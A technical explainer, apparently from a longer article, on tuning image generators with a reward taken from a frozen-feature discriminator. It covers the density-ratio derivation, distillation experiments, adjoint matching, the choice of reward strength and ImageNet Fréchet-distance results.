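where J contains the derivatives of the network's output with respect to its weights. The term with v_θ − v* is the useful signal, and it shrinks to zero as the network improves. The term with ξ averages out to zero over many examples, but its size doesn't shrink.

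If images and noise were single numbers drawn from the standard bell curve, ξ would have a standard deviation between 1 and 1.4, depending on t. At an error of 0.0003, the noise in one example would be more than 3,000 times as large as the signal. With a batch of 500 examples, it would still be over 100 times as large, and it would take a batch of about ten million to make the two equal.

High accuracy is still possible, because training can average over many small steps instead of using one enormous batch. But progress becomes very slow, and Beltran-Velez and colleagues conclude that the error may level off well above what Proposition 3.2 requires.

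Reinforcement learning avoids some of these difficulties because it scores finished images from the model's own sampler. Suppose that the reward is chosen so that the ideal tuned model matches the real data exactly, which is the aim of DRL. Then Beltran-Velez and colleagues show that

|E_p[r] − E_q[r]| ≤ √((λ/2)·(L_RL(p) − L_RL(q)))

L_RL is the reinforcement learning loss, which is the KL penalty minus the average reward, and r can be any property scored between 0 and 1. L_r doesn't appear in the bound, so a property that depends on a few pixels is no harder to guarantee than any other. At λ = 1, guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.05 requires a loss within 0.005 of its minimum. That is also very hard to achieve for a model of whole images, and Beltran-Velez and colleagues describe the bound as generally loose in practice. The bound shows that the loss has the right target, but it doesn't explain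 how training reaches that target.

### Two students that fell short of their teachers

A more direct test is to give ordinary training better data. If a tuned model produces better images than its base model, those images can serve as the training set for another copy of the base model. If this copy, the student, still fails, the cause can't be a shortage of good examples.

Beltran-Velez and colleagues ran this test first on Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model. They tuned a teacher on ImageReward using about 8,000 prompts. They then trained a student, a fresh copy of Stable Diffusion, on the teacher's images for the same prompts, with the standard noise-prediction loss and no classifier-free guidance. The student was trained on roughly 50 times as many prompt-image pairs as the teacher.

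The student's ImageReward score levelled off well below the teacher's. Training stopped after about 9,000 steps because the score on held-out prompts had not improved in five successive checks, made 1,000 steps apart. The result was the same on the training prompts, so a failure to generalize to new prompts does not fully explain the gap.

The other experiment used REPA, one of the ImageNet generators, with a DRL-tuned version as the teacher. This time the student trained without early stopping, for 900,000 steps on about 52 million of the teacher's images. That is about 40 times the size of ImageNet and 150 times the number of samples used in the teacher's reinforcement learning. The run took about 4,050 GPU-hours.

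The student quickly surpassed the base model but levelled off well short of the teacher in all four feature spaces. For scale, DRL had cut the teacher's Fréchet distance on DINOv2 features from 159 to 58. Beltran-Velez and colleagues tried other learning rates and other schedules for replacing the training images, with similar or worse results.

This experiment is the stronger of the two because it ran for so long and measured distance from real images rather than a preference score. It also makes a lack of capacity a less likely explanation. The student has the same architecture as the teacher, so some setting of the student's weights would produce the teacher's images exactly.

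### What the failures leave open

That argument about capacity is incomplete, because the network can represent the teacher's velocity field but may not be able to represent the one that minimizes the student's flow-matching loss. Many velocity fields can produce the same distribution of images, and only one of them minimizes this loss. The teacher's field may be a different one, especially if its reinforcement learning had not fully converged.

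The students also show the limits of only one way to copy a teacher. In on-policy distillation, which several groups developed for flow models in 2026, the student generates its own trajectories. Training then minimizes the squared difference between the student's and teacher's velocities at the states the student visited, as *CapField-OPD* (2026) describes. *Poly-OPD* (2026) trains on the teacher's outputs only as a warm start, then adds an on-policy stage to close the remaining gap between training and sampling.

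On-policy distillation measures errors at the student's own states and replaces the noisy target x₁ − x₀ with the teacher's velocity, which has a single value at each point. But it still uses squared error in velocity. If the REPA student matched its teacher under this method, squared error could hardly be the main obstacle, whereas a remaining gap would make the case against squared error much stronger.

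Training the student to match the teacher's velocity at noised versions of the teacher's images would separate the effect of noisy targets from that of the mismatch between training and sampling. It would remove the noise in the targets but keep the mismatch. Both published experiments had the mismatch, the noisy targets and the squared error, so their results can't show which of these held the students back.

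The theory has a narrower scope than the experiments. Propositions 3.1 and 3.2 concern a deterministic sampler, in which the starting noise determines the whole path. Many samplers add fresh noise at each step, and *Distribution estimation via Flow Matching with Lipschitz guarantees* (2025) explains that this noise prevents errors from growing exponentially. Beltran-Velez and colleagues expect a version of Proposition 3.2 to hold for such samplers, but they don't know how far Proposition 3.1 extends to them. This matters less for their results, because they generated their test images with a deterministic sampler.

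Stochastic samplers can also have this mismatch. *Mitigating Exposure Bias in Discriminator Guided Diffusion Models* (2023) uses a Gaussian approximation to calculate that, in one widely used type, prediction error at each step makes the variance of the partly denoised images larger than in training. This is the same kind of excess spread as in the one-dimensional example.

Adjoint matching, the reinforcement learning algorithm used to train both teachers, also fits the network to noisy targets, which vary randomly from one trajectory to the next. These targets come from the gradient of the reward, so they concentrate on changes that affect the score. This may make the noise less harmful than in ordinary training, but the DRL paper doesn't compare the two directly.

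Beltran-Velez and colleagues suspect that the mismatch between training and sampling is the less important of their two explanations. Their evidence is that reinforcement learning worked much less well when the discriminator learned its features from scratch, even though it could tell real images from generated ones with 95 percent accuracy. The generator learned from its own samples in that run too, so learning from them can't be enough by itself. They infer that much of the benefit may come from pretrained features, because distances between those features better match what people see. However, every run in that comparison used the model's own samples, so the comparison can't show how much those samples contribute.

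Reward-weighted regression keeps the matching loss but gives high-reward samples more weight. Earlier work found that it did worse than methods that follow the reward more directly. Beltran-Velez and colleagues hypothesize that the geometry of squared error may be part of the reason, but they say this still needs testing.

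## How a discriminator becomes a reward

Tuning a generator with a KL penalty moves it towards an ideal model, which the reward determines. Only one reward, up to an added constant, makes this model reproduce the distribution of the real data. Beltran-Velez and colleagues find this reward by working backwards from the formula for the ideal model, and estimate it with a classifier.

### The reward that leads to the data

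At reward strength λ = 1, the ideal tuned model is

p*(x) = p_base(x)·exp(r(x)) / Z

We want p* to equal the data distribution q. Substituting q for p* and solving for r gives

r(x) = log(q(x)/p_base(x)) + log Z

We can drop log Z, which is the same for every image. What remains is the logarithm of the density ratio:

r*(x) = log(q(x)/p_base(x))

This reward is positive for images that the base model produces too rarely, negative for images it produces too often, and zero when the rate is right. It therefore measures what needs correcting rather than image quality, so even a flawless image gets zero reward if the base model already produces images of that kind at the right rate.

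Putting r* into the tuning objective shows what training then optimizes:

E_{x∼p}[log(q(x)/p_base(x))] − KL(p ‖ p_base) = −KL(p ‖ q)

The base model cancels out, so maximizing the objective is the same as minimizing the tuned model's divergence from the data. At any other reward strength λ, the reward would have to be r*/λ to give the same result.

### Estimating the ratio with a classifier

Nobody can calculate r* directly, because there is no formula for the probability of a real photograph. But a classifier can estimate the ratio from samples alone, using real images from the data and as many generated images as needed from the base model.

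Suppose that the classifier trains on equal numbers of real and generated images. The part of its average loss that comes from a particular image x is then proportional to

−q(x)·log D(x) − p_base(x)·log(1 − D(x))

where D(x) is its estimate of the probability that x is real. The loss is lowest where its derivative with respect to D(x) is zero, which means q(x)/D(x) = p_base(x)/(1 − D(x)). Solving for D(x) gives the best possible discriminator:

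D*(x) = q(x)/(q(x) + p_base(x))

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) proved this result in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. The odds D*/(1 − D*) are then q/p_base, so the logit of D* equals r*. If the training set had twice as many real images as generated ones, every logit would rise by log 2, another constant that does not affect tuning.

Consider an invented example in which every image is well formed, deformed or over-smooth.

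| Image type | Share of the data | Share of base model's images | D* | Logit | Share after ideal tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well formed | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.90 |
| Deformed | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.14 | −1.83 | 0.04 |
| Over-smooth | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.29 | −0.92 | 0.06 |

For the deformed images, D* is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.25) ≈ 0.14 and the logit is log(0.04/0.25) ≈ −1.83. Tuning multiplies their share by exp(−1.83) ≈ 0.16, which reduces it from 0.25 to 0.04. The three shares after tuning add up to 1 without any rescaling, so Z = 1.

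Tuning doesn't eliminate the deformed images, because 4 percent of the reference data look deformed too. The best discriminator's logits are exactly the right reward, even though its accuracy is only 65 percent. It would label every well-formed image as real and all the others as generated, which is correct for 90 percent of the real images and 40 percent of the generated ones.

The reward must be the logit of D*. If we used D* itself, the ideal tuned model would produce 69 percent well-formed images, 18 percent deformed and 13 percent over-smooth, which is still far from the data.

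The example also shows a risk in the objective. KL(p ‖ q) is an average over the tuned model's own images, so it penalizes generating images that the data lack more than it penalizes omitting kinds of image that the data contain. The divergence is 0.35 for the base model and 0.11 for a model that generates only well-formed images. Training that stops short of the optimum could therefore score quite well after losing some of the data's variety.

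### From adversarial networks to a fixed reward

Goodfellow and colleagues derived the best discriminator in the paper that introduced generative adversarial networks. They compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. Training alternates between the two networks, and in their experiments each took one step per turn. If both networks have unlimited capacity and training succeeds, the generator matches the data distribution and the discriminator outputs 1/2 for every image.

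Goodfellow and colleagues warned against training the generator for too long without updating the discriminator, because the generator may then turn many noise inputs into the same output. In the example, a generator trained only to maximize D* would produce only well-formed images. DRL can keep its discriminator fixed because the KL penalty changes the optimum to a mixture of 90, 4 and 6 percent, as in the data.

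In 2016, Ho and Ermon introduced generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which applies the adversarial idea to agents that learn by imitating an expert. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) explains that a classifier learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the agent's, and the agent receives a reward for confusing it. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) describes the usual loop, in which the agent acts, the discriminator trains on the new behaviour, and the agent then trains on the updated reward.

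One reward in such methods is −log(1 − D). If DRL used it at λ = 1 in place of the logit, the ideal tuned model would be exactly halfway between the base model and the data, because

p_base/(1 − D*) = p_base + q

In the example, 75 percent of the images would be well formed, 14.5 percent deformed and 10.5 percent over-smooth. Imitation methods can eliminate the remaining difference because they keep retraining the discriminator.

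Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used log D − log(1 − D) as the reward, the same logit as in DRL. They wanted a reward that would remain useful if the agent's environment changed. GAIL's discriminator is unsuitable for this because it ideally ends up at 0.5 everywhere. Their method, AIRL, gives the discriminator a structure that separates the reward from the effects of the environment. It still alternates between training the discriminator and training the agent.

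DRL still uses the discriminator's logit as the reward, but it doesn't alternate between training the discriminator and the generator. Its discriminator always compares the data with the original base model, so the reward doesn't fade as the tuned model improves. Beltran-Velez and colleagues avoid alternating training partly because it is notoriously unstable. However, an error in the discriminator lasts for the whole tuning run, even if the generator starts to produce images unlike any in the discriminator's training set.

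*Refining Generative Process with Discriminator Guidance in Score-based Diffusion Models* (2022) had already used the density ratio to correct diffusion models. The method trains a discriminator to separate real from generated images at every noise level and uses its gradient to correct each sampling step. This leaves the generator's weights unchanged, whereas DRL updates them to include the correction.

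Noise-contrastive estimation, from 2010, is an even older relative. It fits a model by classifying data against samples from a fixed noise distribution. *Direct Discriminative Optimization* (2025) notes that its own method uses the same logistic loss. Goodfellow and colleagues objected that learning slows dramatically once the model is roughly right, because the noise never becomes harder to tell from data. DRL's comparison images are also fixed, but they come from a capable generator, so the discriminator has to learn subtler differences from the start.

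### Why the discriminator works on frozen features

The derivation assumes the best possible discriminator. A real network can represent only some functions, so, as *Improving Discriminator Guidance in Diffusion Models* (2025) points out, the network's estimate of the density ratio is imperfect and the corrected distribution does not match the target. Beltran-Velez and colleagues nonetheless found that a less flexible discriminator works better than the most flexible one available.

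Four discriminators each provided a reward for tuning REPA. Two used frozen features from DINOv2-Large, with either a linear layer or a small neural network on top. The third started from DINOv2-Large and adjusted all of its weights. The fourth used the same architecture but started from random weights, and it provided the worst reward despite its 95 percent accuracy. At λ = 1, the theoretically correct strength, adjusting DINOv2's weights also gave worse results than leaving them frozen.

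Beltran-Velez and colleagues suggest that an unrestricted discriminator can separate the two sets of images using artifacts unrelated to the properties of interest. In the earlier example, suppose a faint checkerboard texture also appears in 95 percent of generated images and 5 percent of real ones, equally often in all three types.

A discriminator that checks only for the texture would be right 95 percent of the time. Its logit would be 2.9 for images without the texture and −2.9 for images with it, whether or not they were deformed. Ideal tuning on this reward would reduce the share of textured images to 5 percent, as in the data, but a quarter of the images would still be deformed.

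The best possible discriminator would use both cues and add their logits. For instance, a deformed image without the texture would get 2.9 − 1.8 = 1.1. But the image type never changes the sign of the logit, so including it doesn't improve accuracy. It lowers the training loss by only about 7 percent. Training therefore puts little pressure on the network to detect deformities, and validation accuracy can't show whether the network detects them.

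DRL's tuning stage worsens the problem for a discriminator that relies on faint textures, because it follows the gradient of the reward with respect to the image, and that gradient mostly changes those textures. Frozen DINOv2 features are more likely to direct the changes towards objects and their parts. They also reduce the estimation problem from a whole image to a single feature vector.

Artifacts are a plausible explanation for the failure, but Beltran-Velez and colleagues did not identify which cues the unrestricted network used. An excessively strong reward may also have contributed, since a more accurate discriminator tends to produce larger logits.

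The comparison also somewhat favoured the frozen features, because it measured results by the Fréchet distance in DINOv2-Large's own feature space. A discriminator trained from scratch could have corrected differences that this distance doesn't measure. The sample images that Beltran-Velez and colleagues show somewhat weaken this objection, since people can judge them without DINOv2.

### What the encoder leaves unchanged

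Restricting the reward to an encoder's features also limits what tuning can achieve. The reward becomes r(x) = h(φ(x)), where φ(x) denotes the features of image x and h is the discriminator's head, the part that turns features into a logit. Two images with the same features receive the same reward, so tuning can't favour one over the other.

Proposition E.1 in the DRL paper describes the result. Let q^φ and p_base^φ be the distributions of features for the real images and for the base model's images. The best discriminator now learns

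h*(z) = log(q^φ(z)/p_base^φ(z))

and at λ = 1 the ideal tuned model is the only solution of

minimize over p: KL(p ‖ p_base), subject to p^φ = q^φ

The tuned model's features have exactly the same distribution as those of the real images, and tuning makes the smallest change to the base model, measured by KL divergence, that achieves this match. The proposition requires a base model that can produce every kind of feature found in the data.

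The proof splits the divergence into two parts:

KL(p ‖ p_base) = KL(p^φ ‖ p_base^φ) + E_{z∼p^φ}[KL(p(·|z) ‖ p_base(·|z))]

Here p(·|z) is the distribution of images with features z. The constraint fixes the first part, because every allowed model has the same feature distribution. The second part is never negative, and it is zero when the distribution of images within each group of identical features is the same as in the base model. The ideal tuned model only reweights whole groups, which leaves those distributions unchanged, so it reaches the minimum.

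If the encoder distinguishes the three image types but gives an image the same features with or without the checkerboard texture, the discriminator learns the logits 0.41, −1.83 and −0.92, and tuning restores the shares of 90, 4 and 6 percent. But 95 percent of the images of each type still have the texture. The texture-only discriminator had the opposite effect, removing the texture and keeping the deformities.

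A fault that the encoder misses can even become more common. Suppose instead that the texture occurs in 40 percent of the base model's well-formed images, in none of its other images and in no real ones. Before tuning, the texture affects 0.40 × 0.60 = 24 percent of all generated images. Tuning raises the share of well-formed images from 60 to 90 percent, but 40 percent of them still have the texture, so it now affects 0.40 × 0.90 = 36 percent of all generated images.

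The choice of encoder therefore determines which faults DRL can repair. An encoder that captures the shape of a face but not a faint texture may be a good compromise for a generator of natural photographs. It would be a poor choice for medical scans if doctors relied on that texture. But the proposition describes only the ideal result. In practice, training changes weights that affect many aspects of an image at once, so it may make the texture better or worse.

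Training also leaves errors in the features themselves. Theorem E.2 bounds them for any function g of the features with values between −1 and 1:

|E_p[g] − E_q[g]| ≤ √(2λΔ) + |E_q̂[g] − E_q[g]|

Here p is the model that training produces, and Δ is how far its reinforcement learning loss is above the minimum. The distribution q̂ is the ideal tuned model for the learned reward, which differs from the data if the discriminator is imperfect. At λ = 1 and Δ = 0.005, the first term is 0.1. Longer tuning can reduce this term, but the other term shrinks only with a better reward.

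### The discriminator in the DRL experiments

The main experiments use a simple discriminator. DINOv2-Large turns the image into one summary vector, and a linear layer converts that vector into 512 numbers, h(x). The logit for an image with class label y is

logit(x, y) = a·h(x) + e_y·h(x) + b_y

All classes share the vector a, while e_y and b_y are specific to class y. Training adjusts the linear layer and these terms but not DINOv2. For any one class, the logit is a weighted sum of DINOv2's features plus a constant.

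The discriminator needs the same label as the generator. Otherwise, a convincing picture of a cat could receive a high reward when the label was "koala". Given that label, the discriminator compares generated koalas with real ones.

Beltran-Velez and colleagues trained the discriminator to minimize the logistic loss on batches of 512, for up to 10,000 steps. They checked it on held-out images every 50 steps and stopped early if 15 successive checks showed no improvement. To save computation, they assembled enough pairs of real and generated images for 20 batches, trained on them for ten passes and then replaced them.

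Most runs add an R1 gradient penalty to the loss:

(γ/2)·‖∇_x D(φ(x_real))‖²

The gradient ∇_x measures how quickly the discriminator's output changes as the pixels of a real image change, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. A larger γ gives a smoother reward near real images. Computing this gradient requires backpropagating through the encoder to the pixels, although the encoder's weights stay fixed. Mescheder and colleagues introduced the penalty in 2018 to stabilize the training of adversarial networks.

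### A linear head is enough for DINOv2

A linear head can detect only some differences between two sets of features. Suppose a single feature has an average of 0 in both sets but is twice as spread out in the generated images. A linear logit that raised the reward for high values would lower it for equally common low values, so the best linear logit is constant and the reward has no effect. A curved function could reduce the spread by rewarding values near 0.

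Proposition E.1 guarantees an exact match of the feature distributions only if the head can represent h*, and a linear head usually can't. Beltran-Velez and colleagues tested whether this matters by adding two nonlinear blocks before the linear layer. The results were similar, so they chose the simpler head. Either most of the correctable differences in DINOv2's features are linear within each class, or the tuning stage can't use the rest.

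### When the gradient penalty helps

The effect of the R1 penalty depends on the reward strength, λ. Beltran-Velez and colleagues tried penalty weights of γ = 0, 10⁻⁵, 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹ on REPA. At λ = 10 with no penalty, the generator collapsed into a narrow range of high-reward images. With the frozen features, a small penalty prevented the collapse and gave better images than λ = 1 without a penalty, judged by both DINOv2 distance and visual inspection. But at λ = 1, every positive penalty made the DINOv2 distance worse.

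The three-type example suggests why. At λ = 1, the true logit is already the right reward, so smoothing it introduces an error. At λ = 10, tuning multiplies each type's share by (q/p_base)¹⁰ before rescaling. Fewer than one image in a million would be deformed or over-smooth, compared with 10 percent of the data. A flatter reward counteracts this overcorrection. If the penalty made every logit ten times smaller, the ideal model would match the data again. This comparison is only rough, because the real penalty acts on the slope near real images and doesn't shrink all logits equally.

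Beltran-Velez and colleagues also conclude that the penalty in DRL keeps tuning stable when the reward is strong, whereas in adversarial networks it deals with vanishing gradients.

However, their other results show that a penalty can help at λ = 1 too. With the best classifier-free guidance setting for each model, adding a penalty of 10⁻⁵ lowered FID from 2.43 to 1.78 for SiT and from 2.14 to 1.50 for REPA. The untuned models with guidance had even lower FIDs, 1.50 and 1.21. A smoother reward probably makes a smaller correction, which may combine better with guidance. The best penalty therefore depends on how developers will sample from the model and which distance they care about.

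### Why Inception features fail

The choice of encoder mattered much more than the choice between the linear and nonlinear heads. Beltran-Velez and colleagues trained a separate linear discriminator on each of seven encoders, tuned REPA with each one at λ = 1 without an R1 penalty, and measured the results in all seven feature spaces. The table gives Fréchet distances without guidance for Inception-v3 and the large versions of the other encoders.

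| Encoder behind the reward | Distance in Inception features | Distance in DINOv2 features | Distance in DINOv3 features | Distance in SigLIP features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned REPA) | 6.43 | 159 | 63.7 | 31.2 |
| DINOv2 | 2.14 | 58.3 | 29.4 | 14.3 |
| DINOv3 | 3.02 | 63.2 | 18.5 | 16.5 |
| SigLIP | 2.34 | 87.1 | 38.8 | 16.1 |
| Inception | 5.68 | 151 | 62.0 | 29.9 |

The DINOv2, DINOv3 and SigLIP rewards all brought the generator much closer to the data, including in feature spaces that their discriminators had not used. The DINOv2 reward more than halved the distance in SigLIP features and reduced it more than the SigLIP reward did. This makes it unlikely that the generator merely exploited peculiarities of one encoder. But these encoders may share weaknesses, and a texture that all of them fail to detect would not affect the distances in the table.

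DINOv2-Large was the best overall choice. It gave the lowest Fréchet distance in five of the seven feature spaces in the full comparison, which also includes the smaller versions of DINOv2, DINOv3 and SigLIP. The smaller DINOv2 encoder was close behind by some measures, with an FID of 2.18.

DINOv2-Large's lead also depends on the measure. With the kernel distance, another way to compare two sets of features, it came first in only four of the seven spaces. In Inception's space, the large SigLIP encoder cut the kernel distance from 2.89 to 0.36, while DINOv2-Large cut it only to 1.16. All these results come from REPA, whose original training had already aligned its internal features with those of the smaller DINOv2 encoder, so the ranking could differ for another generator.

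Inception was the clear failure. Its reward lowered the distance in its own feature space by only 12 percent, compared with 67 percent for DINOv2's reward. A stronger reward and a gradient penalty brought FID down to 3.4, but the distance in the smaller DINOv2's features was still 107, compared with 130 for the untuned model and 44.3 with the default reward from DINOv2-Large.

FID uses Inception features, so these features contain information about the gap between real and generated images, but a linear head may not be able to use it. Beltran-Velez and colleagues suspect that Inception, which was trained only to classify images, doesn't represent perceptual qualities as linear directions in its feature space. The Fréchet distance also compares covariances as well as means, and a linear head can miss differences in spread entirely. A nonlinear head on Inception features would test this explanation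 directly, but Beltran-Velez and colleagues tried the nonlinear head only with DINOv2.

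## Optimizing the discriminator reward: procedure, results and cost

Once the discriminator is fixed, DRL's second stage changes the generator's weights to increase the reward. The discriminator's logit r(x) is the score for each finished image, and its gradient ∇r(x) describes how a small change to each pixel would affect that score. Beltran-Velez and colleagues use this gradient in an algorithm from *Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024).

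### From a reward gradient to a new velocity

Adjoint matching repeats three steps. First, the current generator produces images along noisy paths. For each step of length h, the sampler draws fresh random noise ε and computes

x_{t+h} = x_t + h·(2v_θ(x_t, t) − x_t/t) + √h·σ(t)·ε, where σ(t) = √(2(1 − t)/t)

The term 2v_θ − x_t/t replaces the plain velocity v_θ because it must also compensate for the added noise. With an accurate network and very small steps, the partly denoised images at each time t have the same distribution as they would without the noise.

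Next, the algorithm carries the reward gradient backward along each path. It starts from g₁ = λ∇r(x₁) at the finished image and solves

dg/dt = −[∇_x(2v_base(x_t, t) − x_t/t)]ᵀ g

from t = 1 back to t = 0. The result, g_t, estimates how a small change to the partly denoised image x_t would affect the final reward, multiplied by λ.

Finally, the network learns a new velocity by least squares. The loss at each point on a path is

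‖(2/σ(t))·(v_θ − v_base) − σ(t)·g_t‖²

which is zero when v_θ − v_base = ((1 − t)/t)·g_t. The paths and gradients stay fixed during this step, so it resembles the regression of the first training round, but the target now comes from the reward.

In a one-dimensional example, this produces the right change. Suppose the base model generates numbers from the standard bell curve and the reward is r(x) = x. At λ = 1, the ideal tuned model has the same bell curve with its mean moved from 0 to 1. Solving the backward equation gives g_t = t/(t² + (1 − t)²), so the velocity should change by (1 − t)/(t² + (1 − t)²). This equals the difference between the correct velocities for the two bell curves at every t. For example, it is 1 at t = 0.5 and about 0.12 at t = 0.9.

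The backward equation uses only the base model's velocity. The full gradient of the objective also has terms for how the tuned velocity affects later steps and the KL penalty. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues drop these terms because they average to zero at the optimum and take a lot of computation. *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) points out that the result is generally not the true gradient along the path, but the optimum stays the same.

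Domingo-Enrich and colleagues compared the shortened and full gradients by tuning a text-to-image model on ImageReward for roughly equal running times. The HPSv2 score rose from 17.9 to 24.5 with the shortened gradient and to 21.3 with the full one. The full gradient also preserved more variety among images for the same prompt, so its lower score may be partly because its model had moved less far from the base.

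### Why the sampler must forget its starting noise

The KL penalty applies to the path from noise to image, and every path starts from noise drawn from the same fixed distribution. Tuning can change which images a given starting noise leads to, but not how often that starting noise occurs. This causes a bias if the starting noise influences the finished image.

Suppose half of all starting noises lead to a good image 90 percent of the time and the other half 10 percent of the time, so half of all images are good. If the reward triples the odds of a good image, the ideal tuned model would produce good images 75 percent of the time. But if tuning adjusts each group of starting noises separately, the rates become 96 and 25 percent, which average only 61 percent.

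With a deterministic sampler, the starting noise determines the image, so tuning has nothing to reweight and the share of good images would stay at 50 percent. At the other extreme, if every starting noise led to a good image half the time, tuning would raise the share for each starting noise to 75 percent, and the overall result would be correct.

The sampler therefore has to add enough noise to make the finished image independent of the starting noise. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call such a noise schedule memoryless. The σ(t) used above is about 14 at t = 0.01, 1.4 at t = 0.5 and 0.14 at t = 0.99. The heavy noise early in sampling removes the influence of the starting noise, and the noise then weakens so that the image changes less randomly near the end.

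Other schedules can also erase the starting point, but Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that, within the usual family of samplers, only this one yields a tuned network that generates correctly with any amount of noise, including none. DRL needs this property because it trains with noise and generates its test images without any. The guarantee applies only at the optimum, and Beltran-Velez and colleagues found small differences between the noisy and deterministic samplers after tuning.

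### Keeping the early steps under control

Both x_t/t and σ(t) grow without limit as t approaches 0, which makes the first few steps hard to compute. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues add a small offset to t to avoid dividing by zero, but the steps can still be badly wrong.

For example, with 50 steps and image values with mean 0 and variance 1, the variance of the partly denoised values should be about 0.96 after one step, but the offset formula gives about 2.04. The path has already left the region where the network was trained.

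Beltran-Velez and colleagues hold only the network's velocity constant during each step and solve the rest of the equation exactly. In the same example, their update gives a variance of about 0.98 and needs no extra network evaluations. The improvement was greatest for JiT, one of their four generators. With 50 steps per path, JiT's reward barely rose under the old update. The new update did about as well with 50 steps as with 100, and the old one was still worse than the new one at 100 steps.

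They describe the new update as essential for stable training. The results below therefore depend on both a better sampler and the discriminator's reward, so a fair comparison of DRL with another reward needs the same sampler for both.

Each main run used 100 steps per path and 3,000 weight updates, compared with more than a million in a typical pretraining run. Every batch contained 576 paths, and training used each path five times, so a run needed only about 346,000 generated images. Some reused paths came from a slightly outdated version of the generator, but Beltran-Velez and colleagues saw no resulting loss of quality. They also had to discard points with extreme losses, because a few paths with very large gradients could destabilize training.

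### Setting the reward strength

The reward strength λ enters through the starting gradient λ∇r(x₁). If the logit is exactly log(q/p_base), the ideal tuned model is

p*(x) ∝ p_base(x)·(q(x)/p_base(x))^λ = q(x)^λ·p_base(x)^(1−λ)

At λ = 1, this is the data distribution. Above 1, the exponent on p_base is negative, so the model overcorrects and makes images that were too rare under the base model more common than they are in the data. In the earlier example of well-formed, deformed and over-smooth images, λ = 2 raises the well-formed share to 98 percent, compared with 90 percent in the data.

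In practice, values of λ well above 1 often worked better. Beltran-Velez and colleagues tried 1, 5, 10, 20 and 40 and found that the DINOv2 distance was usually lowest between 5 and 10. At 20, the generated images covered less of the data, and at 40 the model collapsed towards a narrow set of high-reward images. They used 10 by default in their later experiments.

They use values of λ above 1 because larger values often make reinforcement learning work better in practice, but they don't test why. The theory suggests that the runs never reached the ideal model for an accurate reward. Suppose one feature follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in both real and generated images, and the two averages are 1 apart. Ideal tuning moves the generated average by λ, so λ = 10 would carry it 9 units past the real average. A run that gets closer to the data at λ = 10 than at λ = 1 must either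 fall far short of that target or have a reward much weaker than the true logit.

Both causes are plausible. JiT's DINOv2 distance fell from 148 to only 97 at λ = 1, but to 43 at λ = 20, so tuning at λ = 1 left a large gap that could have been corrected. A larger λ sets a target with larger velocity changes, which may compensate for a short run. Most runs in the λ sweep also used the gradient penalty discussed earlier, which flattens the reward. Running λ = 1 for many more updates would help separate the two causes. If the distance fell as far as it does at λ = 10, short training would be the main cause.

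On this reading, the best λ depends on the number of updates, the learning rate and the gradient penalty, and a value that works for one setup may be wrong for another. An extra experiment at λ = 40 also supports the idea of overshooting. Beltran-Velez and colleagues generated images with the velocity

v_base + w·(v_tuned − v_base)

and found that setting w below 1, which applies only part of the learned change, usually gave better results than either the base model or the fully tuned one. The change pointed in a useful direction but was too large.

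Reward strength also affects variety when the reward comes from human preferences. In Domingo-Enrich and colleagues' experiments with ImageReward, raising λ from 1,000 to 12,500 increased the HPSv2 score from 23.3 to 24.5 but lowered a measure of variety from 43.1 to 37.2. The untuned model had scored 56.5 on variety. (Their λ values are on a different scale from DRL's.)

### Results without guidance

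Beltran-Velez and colleagues tuned four models that generate 256 × 256 ImageNet images. SiT and REPA share an architecture that works on compressed images, and JiT works directly on pixels. RAE generates DINOv2 features and decodes them into an image. They generated 50,000 images with each tuned model, spread evenly over the 1,000 classes, and compared them with ImageNet's training images.

The table shows Fréchet distances before and after tuning, without classifier-free guidance. The value of λ that gave the lowest distance is in brackets.

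| Generator | DINOv2 features | DINOv3 features | SigLIP features | Inception features (FID) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiT | 242 → 54.4 (λ = 10) | 88.2 → 19.3 (λ = 20) | 42.6 → 16.9 (λ = 5) | 9.38 → 2.62 (λ = 1) |
| JiT | 148 → 42.8 (λ = 20) | 33.9 → 11.3 (λ = 20) | 39.4 → 21.0 (λ = 20) | 7.16 → 2.73 (λ = 5) |
| REPA | 159 → 40.3 (λ = 5) | 63.9 → 15.6 (λ = 10) | 31.6 → 12.8 (λ = 5) | 6.48 → 2.14 (λ = 1) |
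| RAE | 37.5 → 20.6 (λ = 10) | 6.66 → 4.49 (λ = 10) | 10.2 → 9.13 (λ = 10) | 1.31 → 1.29 (λ = 1) |

All 16 distances fell, many by more than half. The large drops in DINOv3 distance are the most informative, because the reward used only DINOv2 features. Fifteen of the 16 distances improved even at λ = 1 without a gradient penalty, the setting that theory recommends.

Each entry in the table is the result at the best λ for that measure, so one row can describe several different models. SiT's FID of 2.62 comes from the run at λ = 1, which had a DINOv3 distance of 43.8, while its DINOv3 distance of 19.3 in the table comes from a run at λ = 20. A developer has to choose one model and accept worse results than the table shows on some of the measures.

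Choosing λ by the same distance that the table reports could also exaggerate the gains. Beltran-Velez and colleagues therefore measured distances from 50,000 ImageNet validation images that they had not used to choose λ. On these, 15 of the 16 selected models still improved on their base models. For instance, SiT's DINOv3 distance fell from 88.5 to 21.2.

RAE's distance in Inception features was the exception, rising from 2.39 to 2.52 on the validation images. The drop from 1.31 to 1.29 in the table is therefore weak evidence of improvement, especially as each setting had only one tuning run. RAE started much closer to the data than the other generators and already worked in a DINOv2 feature space, so a DINOv2 reward probably had less to correct. RAE was also the least stable to train and needed stricter limits on extreme losses.

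### Better images, less variety

Precision, which reflects image quality, rose for every generator, while recall, which reflects variety, usually fell. In DINOv2 features, tuning raised SiT's precision from 0.47 to 0.73 and lowered its recall from 0.62 to 0.51. REPA's recall fell from 0.67 to 0.62.

The KL objective will probably reduce variety somewhat, because it penalizes producing unrealistic images more than omitting realistic ones. A λ above 1 favours common kinds of real image even more strongly. Beltran-Velez and colleagues acknowledge that their models concentrate on fewer kinds of image when λ is large, though they saw no practical problem at the values they recommend.

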